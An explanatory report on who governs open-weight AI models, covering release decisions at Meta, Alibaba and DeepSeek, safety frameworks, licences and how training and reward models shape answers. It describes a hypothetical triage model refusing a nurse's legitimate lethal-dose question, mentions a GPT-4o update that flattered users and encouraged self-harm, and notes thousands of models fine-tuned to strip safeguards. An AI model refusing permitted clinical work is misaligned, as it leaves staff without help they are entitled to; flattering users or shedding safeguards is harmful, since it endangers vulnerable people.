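# Who Governs Open-Weight AI Models: Training Objectives, Safety Policies and Terms of Use

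## What a developer decides when it releases a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and change. The best-known examples are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, such as Llama from the American company Meta, and Qwen and R1 from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and decides on its release. The developer is usually a private company, and it usually decides by itself what to train the model for, which safety tests to run, whether to release the weights and what others may do with them. The people who use the model, or have it used on them, seldom have any part in those decisions.

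### Weights, and how much else comes with them

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units with connections between them. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. In training, software feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is inaccurate. After enough examples, billions of weights together produce sensible text. Engineers don't write the model's behaviour down as rules that someone could read or amend. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare a model's code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the building. Anyone with the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware can run the model.

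The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, ranks models by how much access developers give outsiders. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At higher levels, people can use it through an app or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API). Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. All of these models are closed, because users never get the weights. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, and at the most open levels they also publish the training data and training code.

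Companies often call open-weight models "open source" when they do not meet the usual standard for the term. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires the code that produced the weights and information about the training data. It does not require the data itself because, according to the initiative's answers to questions about version 1.0, people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe. A few public projects do publish everything, including a Swiss consortium with its national model. Outsiders can therefore run and alter most open-weight models but cannot see what went into them, so the developer's earliest decisions are the hardest to check.

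A model's answers depend partly on system prompts and filters, which are separate from its weights. A system prompt is an instruction that software adds to every request, and filters block certain inputs or outputs. The company controls both on a closed service, but whoever runs a downloaded model can write their own or use none.

### Who makes the leading ones

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far it trailed closed models by finding the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gaps are probably larger because, as Raschka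 notes, the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give similar but not identical lags. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skill alone higher, at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

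Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. Companies decide model by model whether to release weights. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, although both companies became known in this field for releasing weights.

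### From raw data to upload

Developers and the workers they hire begin by collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out what they do not want the model to learn. The effects of these choices are unusually hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the research so far that filtering can keep a whole field of science out of a model but has much less effect on tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to refuse harmful requests.

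The developer then begins pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a large part of why so few organisations make the decisions described here. Everyone else is at most a downstream developer, who builds on, modifies or hosts a model that another organisation trained.

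Pre-training produces a model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. Post-training shapes how it answers and what it refuses. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward sometimes depends on a fact that a computer can check, such as whether code runs, and sometimes on which of several answers human raters preferred. When raters are used, the result depends heavily on who they are and what instructions the company gave them.

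The developer alternates between post-training and testing. It measures what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and may compare the results with limits it has set in a published safety framework. Then its lawyers settle the licence, the legal terms on which others may use, change and pass on the weights. Finally, the developer uploads the weights, typically to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

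Uploading the weights is a separate decision, and a developer can postpone it. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days Kimi was a closed model, and Moonshot could still have fixed it, delayed the upload or withheld the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research into this kind of staged release because it gives developers time to notice unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

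Four decisions in this sequence matter most to people outside the company:

- the training objectives, meaning what the data and the post-training aim at;
- the safety policy, meaning which dangers the developer tests for and what result would make it hold back;
- the release, meaning whether the weights go out, when, and for which version of the model;
- the terms of use, meaning what the licence allows and forbids.

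A developer cannot take back the release of a model's weights, though it can revise its objectives, safety policy and terms when it makes the next model.

### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered its users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If evaluators found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to.

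Someone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer, whereas someone who uses a hosted model only exchanges text with a model that stays with the company. Hugging Face can delete the copy it hosts, and Bengio and colleagues think this makes misuse meaningfully harder for casual wrongdoers. But anyone who saved the files still has them and can post them elsewhere.

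*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do: monitor use, limit it, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these abilities over any copy that is downloaded. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass the result on, and the developer may never find out. Removing safeguards is common, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety group, and Z.ai, which releases open weights itself.

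Some central control survives the release of a large model's weights because the hardware needed to run it is expensive. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000 without servers. Prices change, and small models run on a personal computer, but many people who use a big open-weight model rent it from a hosting company. That company can monitor customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can.

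Permanence also has benefits. A company can retire a hosted model or change it without notice, and customers who built something on it have to adapt. A local copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. When a developer releases weights, it gives up the power to repair those copies and, with it, the power to take them away. Many downstream developers choose open weights because the model can't be taken away from them.

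### Unilateral governance and the ways out of it

Releasing a model's weights shifts power from the developer to anyone who has a copy and the means to run it. These people are rarely the same as the affected people, meaning everyone whose interests the model's use affects, including those who never use it. Governance is unilateral when a developer makes a rule without needing the consent of affected people or being accountable to them.

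Both conditions must hold, and they concern obligation, so voluntary explanation or consultation does not count. A company that explains its reasoning on a blog or runs a survey by choice still governs unilaterally, because it could have skipped the exercise and no objection could have had any effect. A law that forbids certain choices narrows the range, but the developer may still decide alone among the choices that remain. The term applies to single decisions rather than whole companies, and it does not imply criticism, since a rule that one company made alone can be sensible.

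The opposing principle, that anyone affected by a decision is entitled to a part in making it, is an old one in public administration. It is one of the core values of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), whose *Spectrum of Public Participation* distinguishes five levels of involvement: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Four levels are enough for AI developers.

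1. Being informed. The developer tells people what it has decided, and perhaps why.
2. Being consulted. The developer asks people before it decides, and then decides by itself.
3. Sharing the decision. Outsiders have a defined part in it, such as votes or a veto, and the developer cannot go ahead without them.
4. Holding the decision. Outsiders decide and the developer carries it out. The corresponding promise in IAP2 (2022) is "We will implement what you decide."

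The second step covers both "consult" and "involve", which leave the choice with the organiser. The third is stricter than IAP2's "collaborate", where the organiser promises to use people's advice "to the maximum extent possible" but decides what is possible. A quick way to place a real scheme is to ask what happens if the outsiders say no. On the first two steps, the organiser doesn't have to do anything. On the third, the plan stops until the two sides agree, and on the fourth it cannot go ahead.

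Steps three and four end unilateral governance, and step two can end it in part. IAP2 expects an organiser who consults people to report back on how their input affected the result. A developer that has bound itself to do this owes those people an answer, but without such a commitment, consultation places no new limits on the developer.

### A hospital builds a triage assistant

A hypothetical city hospital wants software that reads a nurse's notes on each new arrival in the emergency department and suggests how urgent the case is. It downloads an open-weight model so that patient records stay in the building and the model does not change unexpectedly. The idea is plausible. Nobel and colleagues cite research in which Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at proposing diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

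| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which texts, in which languages, the model learned from | Developer |
| How the model answers and what it refuses | Developer, unless the hospital retrains it |
| Which dangers to test for, and what result would have stopped the release | Developer |
| Whether to publish the weights, and of which version | Developer |
| What the licence allows and forbids | Developer |
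| Which model to download, and what hardware to run it on | Hospital |
| The system prompt and the filters | Hospital |
| Whether to fine-tune the model on the hospital's own records | Hospital |
| Which patients it ranks, and whether a nurse can overrule it | Hospital |
| Whether to install a corrected version later | Hospital |
| None of the above | Patients |

Suppose a man arrives at the emergency department after swallowing a large number of painkillers. The nurse asks the assistant what dose would be lethal at his weight, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to turn away questions about lethal doses. That rule is defensible for a chatbot that anyone might consult alone at night, but it wastes time in an emergency department. Open weights allow the hospital to retrain the model to answer. But Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken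 a model's other safeguards, so the retraining may weaken one that nobody at the hospital thinks to test, and the developer will not know.

In relation to the developer, the hospital is on the first step of the scale. It can read the documentation and the licence, and download another company's model if it dislikes them. The patient is not on the scale. He has no contract with the developer, did not choose the model, and does not know that software helped decide how long he waits unless someone at the hospital tells him. If the software ranks him wrongly, it may be hard to establish who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues consider that question unsettled when someone modifies a model to do harm, and Casper and colleagues find that responsibility becomes harder to trace as more parties handle a model.

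## Who inside the company decides to release

Meta has published a document naming the executives who have the power to approve a model for public download. Alibaba and DeepSeek appear to have published nothing similar, so the evidence about them comes from who controls each company, what its leaders have said publicly and which models it has released.

### Meta's changes of course

Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and still runs it. For three years the company was the best-known American publisher of open weights. It then stopped releasing them, and has since partly resumed.

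| Date | Model | Could the public download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Only researchers who applied, until a copy leaked |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Yes |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Yes, including the largest version |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes, for the two versions Meta released |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Yes |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No, and a month later Meta had still not decided |
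| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

Zuckerberg gave his fullest case for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Much of it was about Meta's own position. Meta had spent years building apps under Apple's rules for the iPhone, and Zuckerberg did not want its AI products to depend on a competitor's closed model in the same way. He expected that if many companies adopted Llama, they would build tools for it and make it cheaper to run, which would benefit Meta. He also thought Meta had little to lose by giving Llama away because, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it did not sell access to its models.

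Three months earlier, he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Meta was not committed to releasing every model and would hold one back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

Fortune (2025) described Llama 4 as a flop, citing complaints that Meta had rushed the release and possibly inflated the model's scores, and signs that Meta was falling behind open rivals such as DeepSeek. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the company's whole AI operation as Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Constantin (2026), Meta paid $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

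In July 2025, Zuckerberg warned in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On a call with investors the same day, he added a commercial reason: some models were becoming so large that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help Meta's competitors. Nine months later, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt labs, and did not release its weights.

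Zuckerberg reversed direction again on 10 August 2026 in another letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that with the new labs running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon." He also described the risks differently, now arguing that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to concentrated power and that wide distribution is itself a protection. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* reported that, alongside the letter, Meta was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

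The second release took a little over nine weeks. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, or weights, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented the model, though Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it by December. It was not Meta's best model even when it came out. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced what the company called its most capable models, available only through its own API and its coding product. Constantin sums up Meta's record as open for the small model and closed for the flagship, but Muse Spark Open is very large. Age fits the record better than size, because Meta had already replaced Muse Spark Open when it released the weights.

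### What Meta gains from each choice

The July 2024 argument for openness depended on Meta not selling access to its models, but Meta now sells it. Developers pay to use Muse models through the Meta Model API, programmers subscribe to Muse Code, and Muse Wonder will go first to paying users of Meta's personal assistant. If Meta published the weights of Muse Wonder, any hosting company could offer the same model at a lower price. The argument that openness costs Meta little therefore no longer applies to its best model, although it still applies to an older one that fewer customers would pay for.

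Zuckerberg's August letter hints at how he values the delay. He wrote of competition between labs that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." He did not say that Meta would hold back each flagship until it had a successor, but a company that placed this value on such a lead would behave much as Meta did in October. He also told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he was publishing his views then because Meta was close to having substantially stronger models.

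Meta still gains a lot from opening a model that it has replaced. Developers learn to build with Meta's tools, and chip makers adapt their products to run the model. The announcement of Muse Spark Open lists support for hardware from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Openness also helps Meta with regulators and politicians. Zuckerberg wants the United States to lead in open models and asks in the letter for looser rules on training data, a request that is more persuasive from a company that publishes some open models. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act exempts developers of genuinely free and open models from some of its paperwork.

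These motives make Zuckerberg's stated principles a poor guide to what Meta will release next, though they don't show that the principles are insincere. In his letter, he mainly calls for everyone to have access to superintelligence, which Meta can provide through a free app while keeping the weights private. The promise to resume open releases covers only "some" models, and nobody outside Meta can hold the company to releasing a particular one.

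### The executives who sign off

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which predates the August letter, sets out how the company approves a model that might be dangerous. Staff first predict what the model will be able to do and state how they plan to release it, anywhere from internal use to open weights. Then they test it, and two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, use the results to assign it a risk level, which determines what protections it needs. After adding those protections, staff assess the remaining danger. Either executive can then ask for more tests, require more protections or approve the release.

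The framework is slightly inconsistent about who makes the final decision. Its passage on decisions gives that power to "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk", while its passage on accountability requires the chief AI officer to approve every deployment. The difference may not matter much, because the chief AI officer supervises the director.

Wang, the chief AI officer, also leads the labs that build Meta's models, so he is responsible for their success and also decides whether they are safe enough to release. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes the AI effort as a bet of more than $100 billion and reports that Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." A strong manager can keep these two duties separate, but the framework leaves Wang to do so largely on his own. Even an employee's confidential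 report of a breach of the framework goes to Wang and the director, as well as to a separate internal compliance team, though Meta promises protection from retaliation.

Outsiders can advise Meta but cannot stop a release. Meta consults external experts "where appropriate" or "where relevant" when it works out how a model might cause a catastrophe, and it decides when their advice is appropriate or relevant. For some dangers it expects to need government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge. This is consultation, the second step on the scale.

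Meta has given outsiders more power elsewhere. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a body of academics, lawyers and former politicians whose rulings on whether particular posts stay up bind the company. This gives the board a real share in a decision, the third step on the scale. Its power covers Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta has announced no comparable power over the release of a model. The board has started to press for independent oversight of AI, and on 1 October 2026 it addressed the builders of AI in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

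The framework's passages on approval don't mention Zuckerberg. He was more candid in August, when he wrote that the chief executives of all the leading labs "have extensive authority over model releases." Wang reports to him, and Meta is unlikely to have published the weights of Muse Spark Open, or withheld those of Muse Wonder, against his wishes.

### The promise of a board role

In the same letter, Zuckerberg said he did not think he or anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed." Meta's independent directors would therefore gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. Heath reported that a new independent board committee would do this. Before then, the board had only general oversight under the framework of whether Meta's products complied with the rules.

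This concession is significant because, under the framework, the executives who apply the release criteria also maintain them. If the directors have to approve the criteria, Wang cannot loosen a limit on his own to release a promising model that exceeds it. A committee that examines every release would also create a record, at least inside the company, of any time Meta ignored its own rules.

Zuckerberg's promise leaves out two details that matter more for open weights than for closed ones. He did not say whether the review takes place before a release or afterwards, when Meta could still withdraw a hosted model but not open weights. He also did not say whether the directors could block a model that fails the review or only write a critical report. Heath expects the real test to come when the committee has to stop a release under heavy commercial pressure.

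Muse Spark Open was an early chance to show the arrangement at work. In the announcement, Meta said the model met its framework's thresholds for release but didn't mention the directors, so it's unclear whether they had approved those thresholds, reviewed the release or even met. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", and under the framework such reports should describe the internal process that recommended the model for release. As of early December 2026, no charter, membership list or decision of the new committee appears to be public.

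Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter*, written for an older committee, gives some idea of what a charter for the AI committee might contain. It requires at least three directors, all independent under the applicable rules, and states that it is not meant to create legally binding obligations by its own force. The privacy committee still has legal backing, because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required Meta to create it. No similar requirement is known for the AI committee, so it's not clear that anyone outside Meta would have grounds to object if the board abolished it.

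### One shareholder with most of the votes

A director can be legally independent, with no job at Meta and no significant business with it, and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg. Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, while its Class B shares, most of which Zuckerberg controls, carry ten. In October 2026, holding companies belonging to Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had about 56.1% of all votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator. That is enough to decide every election to the board.

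The filing describes one use of this power. Meta wanted to create a third class of shares with no votes, which it could sell to raise money, give to employees or use to buy companies. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it. On 20 October the holding companies approved it in writing. Meta did not hold a shareholder meeting or ask any other shareholder to vote, because Delaware, where it is incorporated, did not require it to. Hoffman (2026) explains in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that Zuckerberg can now pay for AI with new shares and keep his controlling stake.

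The independent directors may have done a careful job, since Zuckerberg accepted conditions on when he can sell his new shares, and some later payouts depend on Meta's share price reaching very high targets. But a similar plan from 2016 shows why shareholders might want more than a committee's approval. That year, a special committee approved an earlier class of non-voting shares. Shareholders sued, and their lawyers produced text messages in which one committee member, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had advised Zuckerberg during the negotiations. The company defended the committee's work, then dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial. Andreessen was still a director in April 2025, when Meta's published list of directors consisted mostly of executives and investors.

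A lawsuit restrained Zuckerberg in 2017, and shareholders could bring it because directors owe them legal duties. Directors owe no such duties to a hospital that downloads Llama or to its patients, so neither could sue if a safety committee approved weak criteria. The committee could still be useful, because independent directors have reputations to protect and one who resigned over an unsafe release would cause Meta a great deal of trouble. If the committee works as Zuckerberg described, Meta's releases will depend on more than one person's judgement, but they will still be unilateral because everyone with a say will belong to the company.

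### Why Alibaba opens most of Qwen and keeps the Max models

Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping and cloud computing company, has published the weights of Qwen models since August 2023, in sizes ranging from models that fit on a phone to models that need a rack of servers. It usually offers its top models only as hosted services, as it did with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September. In November 2026 it did the same with Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

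Alibaba's leaders have been fairly open about why they give models away. Joe Tsai, the chairman, has said that free models lead to more applications, and that applications need computing power, which Alibaba sells. Eddie Wu, chief executive of both the group and its cloud business, told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives the Android phone system away and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it needs customers to use that infrastructure. In the quarter when Wu spoke, its cloud revenue was about 39.8 billion yuan, 34% more than a year earlier.

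However, this strategy can lose Alibaba revenue, because a bank in Frankfurt can download Qwen, run it on Amazon's computers and pay Alibaba nothing. With a Max model, the bank has to pay Alibaba for every request. The open models attract developers who might never have considered a Chinese supplier, and those who later want the best version can get it only as a paid service. Because the open and paid models support each other commercially, the split is likely to last even if Alibaba's managers change.

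This explanation is inferred from Alibaba's business, since the company does not appear to have publicly explained in detail why it withheld any particular Max model. Size could be another reason, because Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and few people could run it. Yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have both published models of about that size, and hosting companies welcomed them. Safety could also be a reason, but Alibaba has not publicly made that case, whereas Zuckerberg did for Meta in 2025.

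Changes in Qwen's leadership have raised doubts about how long the open releases will continue. Lin Junyang, the technical lead and the person most outside developers associated with Qwen, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down, and several colleagues left around the same time. Wu wrote to staff that the company would keep its open-source strategy. He kept Zhou Jingren in charge of the laboratory and set up a group, which he joined, to coordinate support for the models. Later that month Alibaba combined the laboratory and its main AI products in one division under Wu.

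Alibaba had been withholding Max models for more than a year before Lin left, so the dates don't support some developers' view that his departure marked the end of Qwen's openness. The reorganisation did bring the laboratory closer to the executive who also has to make the cloud business grow. Lin had cared about Qwen's standing among outside developers. He was well placed to argue for opening a model when the commercial case was weak, and it is unclear who makes that argument now.

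No public charter or policy identifies who at Alibaba approves the release of a given model's weights, and there is no sign that the board votes on releases or that any outside group has a role. Ordinary shareholders have limited influence over who sits on the board. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that includes Tsai and Wu, has the right to nominate a majority of the directors, although shareholders still vote on the nominees.

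### DeepSeek and the views of one owner

DeepSeek publishes its flagship models as well as its smaller ones, and one person seems to control that decision more completely than at any other company. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In early 2025, Bloomberg calculated from Chinese company records that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek, and people connected with High-Flyer held the rest. DeepSeek then had no outside shareholders to ask for a return and, as a private company, did not have to publish accounts. New investors may have changed the ownership shares since.

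Liang rarely speaks in public. His main statement on openness is a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast, and pointed out that OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. In his view, DeepSeek gave up little by publishing, and doing so helped it attract good engineers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He described open source as more a matter of culture than commerce, and said DeepSeek would not become closed.

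DeepSeek does have a commercial interest. It sells access to its models through an API, and its low prices set off a price war among Chinese companies in 2024. In March 2025 it published figures for one day's traffic on its own service. Renting the chips for that day would have cost $87,072, and if every user had paid the full price for R1, DeepSeek would have taken in $562,027. Its real income was much lower, because the app was free and many customers paid less. Still, the figures suggest that a developer can give away its weights and earn money by running the model more efficiently than its competitors. DeepSeek had a rich owner and a small staff, so it could do without the customers who chose another host, whereas Alibaba needs to sell a full range of cloud services.

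DeepSeek kept to this approach with V4, its next major model. In April 2026 it released a preview in two sizes, Pro and Flash, and published the weights of both at once. Pro, the larger, has about 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek could have followed Meta or Alibaba by opening only Flash and charging for Pro.

The public record does not show how DeepSeek reached that decision. The company has not published a release procedure or named an executive who approves the upload, and no outside group is known to have taken part in the decision. Liang made his promise not to turn closed in an interview, and he could abandon it with the next model without breaking any known obligation.

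## Who sets what the model is trained to say and refuse

Engineers and contractors settle most of what a model will say before Liang or Zuckerberg decides whether to release it. They do this by choosing texts for the model to learn from, showing it sample answers and rewarding some answers over others, and seldom by writing down opinions. Their judgements about what is true, polite or dangerous become part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets those judgements too.

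### How judgements become weights

Much of what outsiders know about these choices comes from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored thirteen companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The accompanying reports on Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek cover models released in 2025 (Llama 4, Qwen3 and R1), and the companies may have changed their methods since.

Engineers begin by selecting and filtering the training data. For Qwen3, Alibaba built software that labelled more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for qualities such as educational value and safety, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. The labels helped Alibaba decide what to keep and in what proportions, so someone there had to define what counted as safe. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a DeepSeek policy of filtering out hate speech, pornography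 and violence, and of looking for statistical biases that could affect "the model's values". Developers may also remove dangerous technical knowledge at this stage as a matter of safety policy.

The mix of sources in the training data can have unplanned political effects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found state-controlled media in training data and showed that this material makes models more favourable to the leaders and institutions it promotes. Alibaba appears to have a data deal with China Media Group, the Chinese state broadcaster, though it's unclear whether any of the broadcaster's material went into Qwen3.

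After pre-training, the developer trains the model to imitate example answers written by employees, contractors or older models. For the nurse's question about a lethal dose of painkillers, a contractor could write a reply that gives the dose, declines or offers a helpline number, and the model would learn whichever kind was most common in the examples. Meta bought human-written examples for Llama 4 from outside vendors and added machine-written ones. Alibaba used an older model, QwQ-32B, to generate candidate answers for Qwen3 and had people check accuracy where that model kept failing. Using an older model saves money, but the new model can pick up its habits.

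Next, raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one. The developer defines "best" in written instructions. On a political question, the instructions might favour the answer that presents two sides, the one closest to scholarly opinion or the one that matches a government's position. Where the instructions don't cover a case, raters rely on their own views. Developers increasingly use another model as the rater and give it the instructions as a prompt. For R1, DeepSeek used its V3 model to judge which answers were more helpful.

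The developer then trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)). If 60% of raters prefer A, a reward model that fits their choices scores A about 0.4 points higher than B. The developer then adjusts the main model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In theory, this multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((rA − rB)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but it can still turn an answer preferred by a modest majority of raters into the one users see almost every time.

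Some developers also write a behaviour document, which describes how the model should act and guides the people who write training examples and instruct raters. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec. A few experiments have tried letting the public choose the rules, but otherwise the company writes the document, decides how closely training follows it and can change it at will. If the document is published, outsiders can at least check whether a strange answer is a mistake or intended.

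### What Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose

None of the three companies scored a point for publishing its instructions to annotators or its rules on what the model may and may not say. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and its counterparts on the Chinese companies show that the three disclose more about the data and their general aims.

| | Meta, Llama 4 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | DeepSeek, R1 |
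|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public and licensed data, public Facebook and Instagram posts, chats with Meta AI | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, some of them machine-written | Web pages and e-books for the underlying V3 model |
| List of main public datasets | No | No | No |
| Example answers | Vendors' staff and machine-written text | Older Qwen models, with some human checks | Thousands of worked examples, partly edited by people |
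| Instructions to annotators | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Stated aims | Fewer refusals of harmless requests, less preaching, a natural tone | Helpfulness, engagement and style | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Rules on what the model may say | Hazard categories for a separate filter, Llama Guard | Not published | Not published |

The stated aims give little guidance on contested subjects. "Harmless" could describe an answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square that gives the known facts, or one that avoids the subject because the facts might cause unrest. The instructions to raters would show which meaning the company intended, but the companies keep those instructions private.

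Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 overall and DeepSeek 32, against an average of 41. Meta, which ranked first in 2023, lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and also finished in the bottom half. Open-weight developers as a group were more transparent than closed ones. But outsiders can't read a model's rules, such as one about elections, from its weights, so they mostly have to question the model and infer the rules from its answers.

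Meta has since published more about newer models. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, includes a summary of that model's behaviour.

### Meta's attempt to move Llama to the centre

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that the leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, a line quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). Meta blamed this on the kind of training data available on the internet and said it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue.

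In its announcement, Meta said Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, according to EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*. Meta also said Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to interest.co.nz's *Facebook owner Meta stirs up controversy with new Llama 4 AI*.

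The fall in refusals is fairly easy to interpret because a refusal is usually obvious, but the figures on political lean are much harder to assess. Meta chose the topics, decided what counted as a strong lean, and published the rates without the questions. Experts told Axios that the change looked more like an effort to please the American right than a search for neutrality. Axios also noted that Llama had already given the most right-wing authoritarian answers in an earlier comparison of models. Meta's figures and that comparison can both be accurate, since they cover different versions and different questions, but they show how much the result depends on who designs the test.

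Explaining both sides also requires someone to decide which questions have two sides. Few people would want a balanced answer on whether vaccines contain tracking chips, but many would want one on tax rates. Most difficult cases lie between these, and Meta's staff decided them for Llama 4.

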